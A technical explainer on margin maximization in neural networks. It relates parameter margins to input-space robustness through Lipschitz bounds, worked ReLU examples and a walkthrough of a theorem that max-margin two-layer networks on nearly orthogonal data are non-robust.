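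The gap widens with the number of input dimensions. If the positive example is a 2 followed by a hundred 1s and the negative example is its negation, gradient descent finds a classifier with an ℓ2 margin of about 10.2 and an ℓ∞ margin of about 1.02. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate still has a margin of 2 in both norms. In d dimensions, the ℓ∞ distance can be up to √d times smaller than the ℓ2 distance.

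### Predictor space and parameter space

A linear network has several layers but no activation functions. With k layers, it computes W_k ⋯ W₁x, where W_i is the weight matrix of layer i. The product of these matrices is a single vector β, so the network is the linear classifier β·x. However, gradient descent adjusts the individual matrices, not β directly.

Margin maximization can therefore mean two different things. In predictor space, it means maximizing the smallest value of y β·x / ‖β‖₂, which is the ℓ2 input margin. In parameter space, the quantity to maximize is the smallest output margin divided by ‖θ‖^k, where θ is the vector of all the matrices' entries.

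Many parameter vectors give the same predictor. A linear network with one input and one hidden neuron computes f = v w x, so setting (w, v) to either (1, 1) or (10, 0.1) gives f = x. On training points at −1 and 1, both networks have an input margin of 1, but their parameter margins are 0.5 and about 0.01. The parameter margin therefore depends on both the classifier and the parameters used to represent it.

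For fully connected linear networks, gradient descent avoids such lopsided solutions, and the two notions agree in the limit. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, showed that β converges to the support vector machine's direction at any depth, assuming that the loss goes to zero and that the weights and gradients converge in direction. Ji and Telgarsky later proved the result for gradient flow without assuming convergence in direction. This limit is also the global optimum in parameter space. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro showed that its layers have equal norms and that each layer passes on only the direction to which the next layer responds.

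In such a network, each layer has norm ‖β‖₂^(1/k), so ‖θ‖² = k‖β‖₂^(2/k). Substituting this into the parameter margin gives

parameter margin = ℓ2 input margin / k^(k/2)

The parameter margin is half the input margin in two-layer networks and about a fifth of it in three-layer networks. This ratio depends only on the depth, so the network with the largest parameter margin at a given depth also has the largest ℓ2 input margin.

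Removing connections changes the result, even though the network remains linear. In a two-layer diagonal network, each input has its own pair of weights, so f = Σᵢ vᵢuᵢxᵢ and βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. For a given βᵢ, uᵢ² + vᵢ² is smallest when both weights have magnitude √|βᵢ|, and it then equals 2|βᵢ|. The smallest ‖θ‖² that produces β is the sum of these terms, 2‖β‖₁. Maximizing the parameter margin therefore minimizes ‖β‖₁, which maximizes the ℓ∞ input margin. On the two training examples in the table, the best diagonal network has β in the direction (1, 0), while the best fully connected network has β in the direction (2, 1).

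Both architectures can represent every linear classifier, but they arrange their parameters differently, and this arrangement determines which input norm the parameter margin corresponds to. Gunasekar and colleagues found a similar effect in two-layer linear convolutional networks, where gradient descent favours a small ℓ1 norm of β's frequency components. Faghri and colleagues showed that these networks resist perturbations whose largest frequency component is small. With three or more layers, the corresponding quantity for diagonal and convolutional networks is no longer a norm, so this duality argument does not apply.

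Gradient flow may also fail to find the best diagonal network. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro proved that it can converge to a KKT point that isn't even a local optimum.

### The step that fails in nonlinear networks

In a linear classifier, the vector w is both the parameter vector and the gradient of the output with respect to the input. Its length therefore appears in the parameter margin and also determines how quickly a perturbation can change the output. The two margins are equal because both formulas divide by this length.

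In a nonlinear network, the input gradient is different from the parameters θ. For the two-layer ReLU network Σⱼ vⱼ[wⱼ·x + bⱼ]₊, the input gradient is the sum of vⱼwⱼ over the neurons active at x, so it changes whenever a neuron switches on or off, while θ is the same at every input.

The weight norm still limits the input gradient. Each |vⱼ|‖wⱼ‖ is at most half of vⱼ² + ‖wⱼ‖², so the length of the gradient is at most ½‖θ‖². But the gradient can be much shorter, because some neurons may be inactive and the contributions of others may cancel. The parameter margin therefore gives a lower bound on the input margin, but that bound may be far below the true value.

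Knowing the gradient at x is not enough to determine the input margin either. A common estimate divides the output margin by the length of the input gradient at x. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (Mouton, Theunissen and Davel, 2023) adapts this estimate. It is exact for a linear classifier, but in a nonlinear network the gradient can change between x and the boundary.

Network C from the earlier table shows how the estimate can overstate the distance to the boundary. The network computes [2x + 2]₊ − [−3x + 3]₊. At x = 1.1, only the first neuron is active, so the output is 4.2 and the slope is 2. Dividing the output by the slope gives an estimated distance of 2.1. But the second neuron becomes active below x = 1 and raises the slope to 5, so the boundary is at x = 0.2, which is 0.9 away.

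The parameter margin can therefore rank two networks in the wrong order, as it did for networks B and C. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir prove that on some data sets every KKT point is non-robust, so the problem is not limited to small examples.

Raw output margin can be an even worse guide to distance from the decision boundary in networks that are not homogeneous. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) constructs a deep network with normalization layers and an input whose output margin stays above a fixed constant, even though an exponentially small perturbation flips the input's predicted label.

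Working in predictor space avoids the problem for linear networks, but a nonlinear network has no single vector β whose length could serve as the denominator. Vardi's survey therefore calls margin maximization for nonlinear predictors "generally not well-defined" and presents the theorem for homogeneous networks as a result about parameter space. Soudry and colleagues had also cautioned that it was unclear how to translate a preference in parameter space into one in predictor space, except in special cases such as deep linear networks.

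### How the word "margin" is used

Mouton and colleagues complain that researchers use "margin" interchangeably for output, input and hidden margins. A hidden margin is the distance to the decision boundary in the space of some layer's activations.

The linear theory does apply to the last layer, as a special case. If h(x) denotes the activations that feed into this layer and v denotes its weights, the output is v·h(x), which is linear in h(x). Soudry and colleagues observe that if h stops changing during training and separates the classes, gradient descent on v finds the max-margin classifier of these features. The resulting margin, y v·h(x)/‖v‖₂, is the distance the features must move to reach the decision boundary. But an attacker changes x, and a small change in x may move the features a long way.

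| Quantity | Definition | Names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Output margin | y f(θ; x), or with several classes, the true class's score minus the highest other score | Margin, logit margin |
| Parameter margin | Smallest output margin divided by ‖θ‖^L | Normalized margin (Lyu and Li) |
| Parameter margin in another norm | The same, with a different norm of θ | Margin (*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*) |
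| Predictor-space margin | Smallest y β·x / ‖β‖₂, for linear networks only | ℓ2 margin |
| Last-layer margin | y v·h(x) / ‖v‖₂ | Hidden margin, margin in penultimate-layer features |
| Input margin | Length of the smallest perturbation of x that changes the prediction | Margin, robustness margin (Smorodinsky and colleagues) |

The distinction matters in practice when margins are used to predict which of several trained image classifiers will be most accurate on new images. Mouton and colleagues found that input margins did not predict this for most of their tasks, although earlier work had found that hidden margins did. Input margins became good predictors only when the researchers restricted the perturbations to the three to eight directions in which the training images vary most.

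Some papers clearly distinguish the quantities. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) defines the logit margin and the distance to the boundary separately, and notes that the boundary is where the logit margin is zero. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues write that gradient descent maximizes the margin in input space for linear classifiers, but that results for deep networks suggest it maximizes the margin "in the logit space".

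Other papers switch between the two margins. *Position* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) cites Lyu and Li's experiments as evidence that the normalized margin grows in penultimate-layer features, although Lyu and Li's theorem concerns the output margin relative to the size of all the weights. *ImpMIA* (2025), which uses the KKT conditions to infer whether an example was in a network's training set, keeps only the smallest gap between the true class's score and any other class's score. The paper's justification is that a single competing class typically determines the distance to the decision boundary. But the class with the smallest gap may not have the nearest boundary. If two classes trail the true class by 1 and 2, and the gaps shrink by 1 and 4 per unit of distance, the boundary with the second class is nearer, at a distance of 0.5 rather than 1.

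The link between the two margins is more qualified in the leading theoretical papers than in their summaries. Lyu and Li write in their abstract that "margin is closely related to robustness", but they explain in the body that the relation is a lower bound involving a Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. Smorodinsky and colleagues describe convergence to a KKT point as "pushing the network's decision boundary farther away from the training instances". This is accurate for the two-neuron network they study, but they add that the connection is "not absolute" and cite settings where KKT points have provably suboptimal input margins.

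Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir trace the confusion to geometric intuition from linear predictors, which suggests that "maximizing the margin is equivalent to maximizing the robustness". They expect readers to find their non-robustness result surprising for this reason.

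## How much input distance does a large parameter margin guarantee?

In a fully connected ReLU network with L layers, the ℓ2 input margin is at least L^(L/2) times the parameter margin. However, a network with a tiny parameter margin can still have a very large input margin. On one data set of 10,000 points, ranking three networks by parameter margin gives the reverse of their ranking by input margin.

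### From output margin to distance

If a network has Lipschitz constant K, moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most K·r. If a training point has output margin q, an attacker has to change the output by q to reach the decision boundary, so the perturbation must have length at least q/K:

input margin ≥ output margin / K

The same argument works in any norm, as long as K and the input margin use the same one. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states it for general ℓp norms.

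With more than two classes, an ℓ2 attacker can lower the true class's score while raising another, so the output margin can shrink by up to √2·K per unit of input distance. The guaranteed distance is therefore the output margin divided by √2·K. For ℓ∞ attacks, the divisor is 2K.

A large output margin alone does not ensure a large input margin. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) therefore includes a separate term for the input margin in the training loss, computed from Lipschitz bounds.

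The bound is exact when the output falls at the full rate K along the entire shortest path to the boundary. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers designed to have this property, with an output equal to the distance to the boundary. In most networks the output falls more slowly than K along most of the path, so the true distance is larger than q/K. But *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves that some function with the same Lipschitz constant attains the bound, so nobody can improve it using only q and K.

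### From the weights to the Lipschitz constant

The parameter margin is the output margin divided by ‖θ‖^L instead of by K. It still guarantees some input distance, because the size of the weights limits K. For a bias-free fully connected network with weight matrices W₁, …, W_L, the argument has four steps.

1. A matrix W lengthens a vector by at most its spectral norm ‖W‖₂, which is its largest singular value. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. Each layer therefore magnifies a change in its input by at most ‖W‖₂.
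2. The factors multiply from layer to layer, so K is at most ‖W₁‖₂ × ⋯ × ‖W_L‖₂.
3. The spectral norm is at most the Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. So K is also at most ‖W₁‖_F × ⋯ × ‖W_L‖_F.
4. The squared Frobenius norms add up to ‖θ‖². A product of L positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are all equal, so the product of the squared norms is at most (‖θ‖²/L)^L. Taking the square root gives K ≤ ‖θ‖^L / L^(L/2).

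Substituting this into the distance bound gives

ℓ2 input margin ≥ L^(L/2) × parameter margin

The factor L^(L/2) is 2 for two layers, about 5.2 for three and 16 for four. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2016) proves the bounds in terms of spectral and Frobenius norms. Lyu and Li rely on that result to state that the normalized margin is a lower bound on ℓ2 robustness in fully connected networks. Step 4 slightly strengthens their statement by adding the factor L^(L/2).

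The guarantee still holds with first-layer biases. They add a constant to each neuron's input, which doesn't change the bound on K. But they count towards ‖θ‖, so the guarantee is weaker than it needs to be.

For some networks, the guaranteed distance equals the true distance. In a fully connected linear network with the largest possible parameter margin, the ℓ2 input margin is L^(L/2) times the parameter margin, as the formula for linear networks showed. The guarantee is also exact for the poor KKT point with inputs (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼). That network's parameter margin of 0.125 guarantees a distance of 0.25, and its output falls to zero 0.25 away from each input. For the better two-neuron network, the guaranteed distance is 0.52, about half the true distance of 1.03.

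Since the ℓ∞ distance can be up to √d times smaller than the ℓ2 distance in d dimensions, the guarantee for ℓ∞ attacks is

ℓ∞ input margin ≥ L^(L/2) × parameter margin / √d

This conversion assumes the worst case, in which the output is equally sensitive to every pixel. If only a few pixels affect the output near a given image, the input margin there can be nearly the same in both norms.

### Convolutional layers

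A convolutional layer applies one small filter at many positions in the image. The filter's weights appear once in θ but many times in the matrix W that describes the whole layer. Therefore ‖W‖_F is larger than the norm of the filter's weights, and step 4 does not hold as written.

The correction depends on how much the filter's positions overlap. At each position, the squared length of the output is at most the squared length of the filter times the squared length of the image patch under it. Adding this up over all positions counts each pixel once for every patch that contains it. If no pixel belongs to more than m patches, the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most √m times the length of the filter. When the patches are disjoint, m is 1 and the filter's length needs no correction. *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) uses the same overlap count to bound how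 many examples a network needs.

An h by w filter that moves one pixel at a time has m = hw, so the correction √m is 3 for a 3 by 3 filter and 5 for a 5 by 5 filter. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba, 2024) proves a sharper version that replaces the filter's length with a tensor norm that is never larger. The factor √(hw) remains, and some filters attain it. For example, a one-dimensional filter with three weights of 1/√3 has length 1, and it multiplies a constant signal that wraps around at the ends by 3/√3 = √3.

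The corrections multiply across layers. Lyu and Li trained a version of the image classifier VGGNet with 13 convolutional layers of 3 by 3 filters, for which the combined correction is 3¹³, or about 1.6 million. Their smaller network, trained on handwritten digits, has one layer of 5 by 5 filters, one of 3 by 3 filters and two fully connected layers. After 10,000 passes through the data, its smallest output margin divided by the product of the layers' lengths was 0.00118. The filters contribute a correction of 5 × 3 = 15 and the ten classes a factor of √2, which multiply to about 21.2. If the filters move one pixel at a time and the pooling regions don't overlap, the guaranteed ℓ2 distance is 0.00118/21.2, or about 0.00006. When Lyu and Li attacked this network and less-trained versions of it, their robustness still differed visibly at distances above 0.3, more than 5,000 times the guaranteed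 distance.

Brau and colleagues explain that standard attention layers, the main component of language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant because the input also determines the weights that the layer applies to it. A bound on the size of the parameters therefore can't provide a guarantee that holds over all inputs for networks with these layers.

### Why a small parameter margin proves nothing

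A large parameter margin rules out a very small input margin, but the converse is false. A network with a small parameter margin can have any input margin the data allow.

One reason is that, as in linear networks, many parameter vectors can give the same function. In a two-layer ReLU network, multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number α and divide its output weight by α. Since [αz]₊ = α[z]₊, the neuron's contribution does not change at any input. *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) describes this symmetry for ReLU networks in general. The neuron's share of ‖θ‖² does change, to

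α²‖(wⱼ, bⱼ)‖² + vⱼ²/α²

where (wⱼ, bⱼ) is the vector of incoming weights and bias. This sum grows without limit as α becomes very large or very small. Anyone can therefore make the parameter margin as small as they like without moving the decision boundary.

The sum also has a minimum. The product of its two terms is the same for every α, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, and it is then 2|vⱼ|‖(wⱼ, bⱼ)‖. Adding up the neurons gives the smallest squared norm that rescaling can achieve:

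smallest ‖θ‖² = 2 Σⱼ |vⱼ| ‖(wⱼ, bⱼ)‖

For example, a neuron with w = (3, 4), b = 0 and v = 1 contributes 25 + 1 = 26 before rescaling and 2 × 1 × 5 = 10 after the best rescaling. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014) used this argument to show that penalizing the squares of all the weights is equivalent to fixing each neuron's incoming weights at length 1 and penalizing the absolute values of the output weights. *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2023) gives the version that includes biases.

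Comparing networks at their best rescaling is fair because gradient descent tends to balance a network's weights. The KKT conditions require each neuron's output weight to have the same norm as its vector of incoming weights and bias, which is the balance that minimizes the sum. Training also approaches this balance as the weights grow. Du, Hu and Lee (2018) proved in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* that gradient flow keeps the difference between the squared norms of any two layers constant, so layers that start with squared norms of 5 and 3 may later have 1,005 and 1,003.

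Even at the best rescaling, however, the parameter margin can be a very poor guide to distance.

### Three networks on the same data

Vardi and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a data set of d points in d dimensions. Point i has √d in coordinate i and 0 everywhere else. Half the points are labeled +1 and the other half −1. For d = 10,000, each point's nonzero coordinate is 100. Points with opposite labels are then 100√2 ≈ 141 apart, so no classifier can have an ℓ2 input margin above half that distance, about 70.7.

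Networks A and B below are theirs, and Network C merges the neurons of B. They are unrelated to the small networks labeled A, B and C earlier. Before rescaling, the output weights in all three new networks are +1 for neurons that support the positive class and −1 for the others.

- Network A has one neuron for each training point. The neuron's weight on its own coordinate is 0.02, its other weights are 0, and its bias is −1.
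- Network B also has one neuron for each point, but the weight is 0.01 and there is no bias.
- Network C has one neuron for each class. The neuron has a weight of 0.01 on each of the 5,000 coordinates that belong to its class, and no bias.

All three networks have an output margin of exactly 1 at every training point. In Network A, for example, the neuron for a given training point outputs 0.02 × 100 − 1 = 1 at that point, while every other neuron receives −1 and outputs 0.

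The rescaling formula gives the smallest ‖θ‖² for each network. In Network A, each neuron's incoming vector has length √(0.02² + 1²) ≈ 1.0002, so the 10,000 neurons give ‖θ‖² ≈ 2 × 10,000 × 1.0002 ≈ 20,004. In Network B, the length is 0.01, so ‖θ‖² is 200. In Network C, each of the two neurons has length 0.01 × √5,000 ≈ 0.707, so ‖θ‖² is about 2.83. Since these networks have order 2 and an output margin of 1, the parameter margin is 1/‖θ‖².

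The input margins take a little more work.

In **Network A**, a perturbation shorter than 50 cannot switch any neuron on or off. The other neurons stay off until their coordinates reach 50, and switching off the point's own neuron requires lowering its coordinate from 100 to 50. A perturbation of exactly 50 can bring the output to zero, which Vardi and colleagues count as positive, so it flips the negative points. Flipping a positive point requires a perturbation longer than 70.7, because the attacker also has to raise a coordinate of the other class past 50 to make the output negative. The ℓ∞ input margin is also 50, since changing every coordinate by less than 50 still switches no neuron on or off.

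In **Network B**, all the other neurons are exactly at their kinks at each training point. Raising the 5,000 coordinates of the opposite class by 0.02 each switches on 5,000 neurons and changes the output by 5,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 1, enough to reach the boundary. This perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 0.02 × √5,000 ≈ 1.41 and an ℓ∞ size of 0.02.

In Network C, the attacker can also lower all 5,000 coordinates of the point's own class, since they all feed into the same neuron. Changing all 10,000 coordinates by 0.01 changes the output by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. This change has ℓ2 length 0.01 × √10,000 = 1 and ℓ∞ size 0.01.

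| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest ‖θ‖² | 20,004 | 200 | 2.83 |
| Parameter margin | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 0.35 |
| Guaranteed ℓ2 distance | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| ℓ2 input margin | 50 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Guaranteed ℓ∞ distance | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0071 |
| ℓ∞ input margin | 50 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

C has the largest parameter margin and A the smallest, but the order is reversed for the input margin. C's parameter margin is about 7,000 times A's, while its input margin is 50 times smaller in ℓ2 distance and 5,000 times smaller in ℓ∞ distance.

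The guarantee holds for all three networks. It is nearly tight for C, where the true ℓ2 distance is 1.41 times the guaranteed distance, but for A the true distance is about 500,000 times the guaranteed distance. Someone who knew only the parameter margins could conclude that C's boundary is at least 0.71 from every training point, but almost nothing about A.

Network C is no more robust than a linear classifier. The linear classifier with the largest ℓ2 input margin on these data has weights of +0.01 and −0.01 on the coordinates of the two classes, and its input margin is also 1. Network A's input margin is 50 times larger because its nonlinearity keeps small changes in the other 9,999 coordinates from affecting the output.

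### Where the guarantee loses Network A's distance

Sokolić and colleagues order their bounds on input distance, starting with one that uses the network's sensitivity near one training point and ending with one that uses the size of all its weights. Each bound is at most as large as the previous one, so comparing them shows which step loses the guaranteed distance. The table gives these bounds for the three networks, along with the bound based on ‖θ‖². Each entry is the output margin, 1, divided by the quantity named on the left.

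| Divisor | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest input gradient within the input margin | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest input gradient anywhere | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Product of spectral norms | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Product of Frobenius norms, without biases | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| ½‖θ‖², with biases | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.71 |

For A, the local bound is exact because only one neuron is active within distance 50 of a training point, and the input gradient there has length 0.02. The global bound is 100 times smaller because all 10,000 neurons can be active together at an input whose coordinates all exceed 50. No such input lies near the training data, but a global Lipschitz constant must hold there too.

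Replacing spectral norms with Frobenius norms loses another factor of 100. The rows of A's first weight matrix point in 10,000 different directions, so no single input change can have its full effect on all of them, and the spectral norm is only 0.02. The Frobenius norm ignores the angles between rows and is 2, the value the spectral norm would have if all the rows were parallel. Sokolić and colleagues show how this difference grows with depth. For L square matrices of width M with orthonormal rows, the product of spectral norms is 1 and the product of Frobenius norms is M^(L/2). With three layers of width 100, the two products differ by a factor of 1,000.

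The last factor of 50 comes from the biases, which count towards ‖θ‖ but do not make the output more sensitive to the input.

The product of spectral norms happens to equal the true global constant for all three networks, but it is usually too large as well. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that this bound holds for any activation function that never magnifies differences, so it doesn't use the fact that the slope of ReLU is always between 0 and 1. For example, the network [x]₊ + [−x]₊ computes |x| and has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the product of its spectral norms is √2 × √2 = 2. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, while keeping the weights, gives |x| + |−x| = 2|x|, whose Lipschitz constant is 2.

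A network's sensitivity near its training points can thus change without a matching change in its weight norm. The two margins can grow at different speeds during training, as Lyu and Li observed.

### Why a bias buys distance and costs weight norm

The neurons in networks A and B point in the same directions, and the networks differ only in where those neurons switch on. A neuron switches on at the hyperplane w·x + b = 0, which lies at a distance D = |b|/‖w‖ from the origin. In B, D is 0, so each neuron's hyperplane passes through every training point except its own. In A, D is 50, so each hyperplane lies halfway between the origin and the neuron's own training point.

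Moving the hyperplane costs weight norm for two reasons. The neuron has less room to climb from 0 to an output of 1 at its own training point, so w has to be larger. A's weights are twice as large as B's for this reason. The bias itself also counts towards the norm. Since |b| = D‖w‖, the length of the incoming vector is

‖(w, b)‖ = ‖w‖ √(1 + D²)

For A, this is 0.02 × √2,501 ≈ 1.0002, and nearly all of it comes from the bias. Boursier and Flammarion prove a matching result for functions of one input. If a network may add a straight line that doesn't count toward the norm, the smallest ½‖θ‖² needed to represent a function is the sum over its kinks of the change in slope times √(1 + x²), where x is the position of the kink. If the biases did not count either, the factor √(1 + x²) would disappear and a kink's contribution would not depend on its position. But gradient descent updates biases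 in the same way as weights, so the norm that it implicitly keeps small includes them.

In return, the bias creates a gap that the attacker has to cross separately in each coordinate. Switching on m neurons requires raising m coordinates by more than D, so the perturbation must have an ℓ2 length of at least D√m. In B the gap is zero, so the attacker can spread a tiny change over 5,000 coordinates and get a response from all of them. In A, switching on one additional neuron requires a perturbation of ℓ2 length 50.

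The next table covers kink positions between these two cases, with each neuron's weight and bias set to keep all output margins at 1.

| Position of the kink | Weight | Bias | Parameter margin | ℓ2 input margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Network B) | 0.01 | 0 | 0.005 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.0101 | −0.0101 | 0.0035 | 19.8 |
| 10 | 0.0111 | −0.111 | 0.00045 | 56.6 |
| 25 | 0.0133 | −0.333 | 0.00015 | 70.7 |
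| 50 (Network A) | 0.02 | −1 | 0.00005 | 50 |

Moving the kinks from 0 to 1 reduces the parameter margin by only 30% but multiplies the input margin by 14. The best attack now lowers the point's own coordinate by 2 and raises 97 coordinates of the other class to 2, for a length of 2 × √98 ≈ 19.8. With the kinks at 25, the input margin is 70.7, the largest possible on these data. Network A's kinks are too high, because each point's own neuron switches off after a change of only 50. The network with kinks at 25 has larger parameter and input margins than A, so the two margins don't always conflict. But as the kinks move from 25 down to 0, each reduction in the bias raises the parameter margin and lowers the input margin.

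How much a bias adds to the squared norm depends on the scale of the inputs. If all the training points had length 1 instead of 100, a kink halfway to the point would have D = 0.5 instead of 50, and network A would need 2.24 times B's squared norm instead of 100 times. The networks would still rank C, B, A by parameter margin and A, B, C by input margin.

C has a large parameter margin because each of its neurons handles 5,000 points. The weight vectors for these points are at right angles, so their sum is only √5,000 ≈ 71 times as long as one of them, while 5,000 separate neurons add 5,000 times as much to ‖θ‖² as one does. Merging the neurons therefore divides ‖θ‖² by about 71. It also makes each neuron respond to 5,000 coordinates, which reduces the ℓ2 input margin from 1.41 to 1.

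None of the three networks satisfies the KKT conditions, so gradient flow would not converge to any of them if it trained all the weights and biases. The conditions require each neuron's weight vector to be a linear combination of the training points, and its bias to be the sum of the coefficients. In Network A, the coefficients sum to 0.0002, but the bias is −1. In Network C, they sum to 0.5, but the bias is 0.

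A small change to C does produce a KKT point. Each neuron gets a weight of 0.0075 on the coordinates of its own class, −0.0025 on those of the other class, and a bias of +0.25. The neuron then outputs 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 at a point of its own class and receives −0.25 + 0.25 = 0 at a point of the other class. This shortens the incoming vector from 0.707 to 0.612, so the parameter margin rises from 0.35 to 0.41. The ℓ2 input margin is still 1.

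This network has positive biases, whereas the robust networks have negative ones. A positive bias supplies part of the output at the neuron's own training points, so the weights can be smaller. The neuron needs larger weights to overcome a negative bias, but that bias keeps it off near the other points. Vardi and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind, which shows that every KKT point on certain data sets is non-robust.

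## On which data does margin maximization provably give non-robust networks?

Two-layer ReLU networks that maximize the parameter margin are provably non-robust when the training data consist of many nearly orthogonal inputs, or of many clusters whose centres are nearly orthogonal. In both cases another network has a much larger input margin on the same data, but gradient flow does not converge to it.

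### Nearly orthogonal training points

Vardi and colleagues consider m training points in d dimensions, each of length √d, which is about the length of an input whose coordinates are all about 1 in size. Let p be the largest absolute inner product |xᵢ·xⱼ| between two different training points. Then p is 0 if all the points are orthogonal to each other, and close to d if two of them almost coincide.

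A robust network exists whenever p is well below d. Like Network A, it has one neuron for each training point. Writing q for p/d, neuron j has

wⱼ = 2xⱼ / (d(1 − q)),  bⱼ = −(1 + q)/(1 − q),  vⱼ = yⱼ

The input to the ReLU in neuron j is then exactly 1 at the neuron's own training point and at most −1 at every other. The weight vector has length 2/(√d(1 − q)), so a perturbation of length (1 − q)√d/4 changes this input by at most ½. This is too small to switch any neuron on or off, so the prediction doesn't change. The input margin is therefore of order √d. No classifier can improve on this by more than a constant factor, because two points of length √d are at most 2√d apart.

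The non-robustness theorem requires a limit on the number of training points:

m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1))

Let c be the share of training points that have the rarer label. For every KKT point of the max-margin problem, Vardi and colleagues prove that a vector

z = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, with η > 0,

flips the whole training set. The output is at most −1 at xᵢ − z for every positive example and at least 1 at xᵢ + z for every negative one. The length of z is O(√(d/(c²m))), which means at most a constant times √d/(c√m).

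So the attack gets shorter as the training set grows. If the points are orthogonal and m is a fixed fraction of d, the length of z stays bounded while the robust network's input margin grows like √d. If the points are drawn at random from the sphere of radius √d, p is very likely to be at most √d log d. The theorem then applies to about √d/log d points, and for that many points z has length of order d^(1/4), up to a logarithmic factor.

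The theorem doesn't cover the earlier example with networks A, B and C, because that example has 10,000 orthogonal points in 10,000 dimensions and the limit for p = 0 is (d + 1)/3, or 3,333 points. It does cover a smaller version with 3,332 of the points, half of them positive. One KKT point for this version is a network with a single neuron for each class. Before the weights are balanced between layers, each neuron has a weight of 0.00875 on the coordinates of its own class, a weight of −0.00125 on those of the other class, and a bias of 0.125. This network's ℓ2 input margin is √(d/m) ≈ 1.73. A network with one neuron per point, built like Network A, still has an input margin of at least 50.

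In the next table, the number of points varies, but they remain orthogonal, with balanced labels, in 10,000 dimensions. The second column gives the attack length at which the proof's constants guarantee that the output of any KKT point reaches zero. The third gives the input margin of the two-neuron KKT point, which is √(d/m) in every row.

| Training points | Length that suffices at every KKT point | Input margin of the two-neuron KKT point | Input margin with one neuron per point |
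|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63.3 | 31.6 | at least 50 |
| 100 | 20.2 | 10 | at least 50 |
| 1,000 | 7.0 | 3.2 | at least 50 |
| 3,332 | 4.6 | 1.7 | at least 50 |

The two-neuron solution shows that the rate √(d/m) can be improved by at most a constant factor for balanced labels. It also shows that margin maximization does no harm when there are only two points, one from each class. In that case √(d/m) is 70.7, which is half the distance between the points and therefore the best possible.

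For points that are not exactly orthogonal, the theorem is weaker in practice than it looks. The general bound in the proof is 18√2·√d/(c√m), where 18√2 is about 25.5. With balanced labels, this is less than √d only if m is above 2,592. But in 10,000 dimensions, the inner product of two random points has a standard deviation of 100, so the largest among a dozen points is typically around 250. The condition then allows only about 13 points, so for random data the theorem becomes informative only in much higher dimensions.

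### How the proof works

The proof uses only the KKT equations for wⱼ and bⱼ. They imply that the input to neuron j's ReLU at any x is

wⱼ·x + bⱼ = vⱼ Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ sᵢⱼ (xᵢ·x + 1)

If x is a training point, its own term contains the factor d + 1, while every other term contains a factor of at most p + 1. The limit on m ensures that m of these smaller factors add up to at most (d + 1)/3.

Consider a positive example xᵢ. The neurons with positive output weights support its classification, and those with negative output weights oppose it.

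**Every training point has an output margin of exactly 1.** Suppose one had a larger margin. Its λ would be zero, so no neuron's weights would contain it, and its output would consist only of small terms from other points. For these terms to sum to more than 1, some other point r would need a coefficient, summed over the neurons of one sign, above 1/(m(p + 1)), which is at least 3/(d + 1). The large term in r's own output would then be more than 3, and the small terms could cancel at most two thirds of it. So r would also have an output margin above 1, which would make its λ zero and contradict its large coefficient.

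**The attack does not strengthen the supporting neurons.** Let u = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, so that the attack moves xᵢ in the direction −u. For every training point,

yᵢxᵢ·u ≥ d − mp

because the point's product with itself contributes d and each other point takes away at most p. The limit on m makes the right-hand side positive. A supporting neuron's weight vector is a sum of the vectors yᵢxᵢ with coefficients that are never negative, so wⱼ·u cannot be negative either. Moving against u therefore never raises the neuron's activity.

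The attack activates the opposing neurons. Their weight vectors are sums of the vectors −yᵢxᵢ, so moving against u raises wⱼ·x + bⱼ. A neuron doesn't affect the output while this value is negative. But a neuron that is off at xᵢ has no xᵢ term in its weights, so only small terms can make the value negative. Choosing η₁ = (p + 1)/(d − mp) raises the value to at least zero for every opposing neuron, and all further movement lowers the output.

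The output then falls at a rate that depends on the total size of the opposing neurons. This total can't be small, because these neurons must output −1 at every negative training point. There are at least cm such points, and each needs a total coefficient of roughly 1/d. Since each coefficient contributes about d to the response, a further step η₂ along −u lowers the output by about cm·η₂. A step of about 2/(cm) therefore takes the output from 1 to −1.

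The vector u is a sum of m nearly orthogonal vectors of length √d, so its length is only about √(md). Multiplying u by 2/(cm) gives an attack of length about 2√d/(c√m). More training points make the attack shorter because the network's response to u grows in proportion to m, while the length of u grows in proportion to √m.

This also shows why c matters. If only one training point in a thousand were negative, the opposing neurons could be small, and the attacker might have to move a positive point much further to change its classification.

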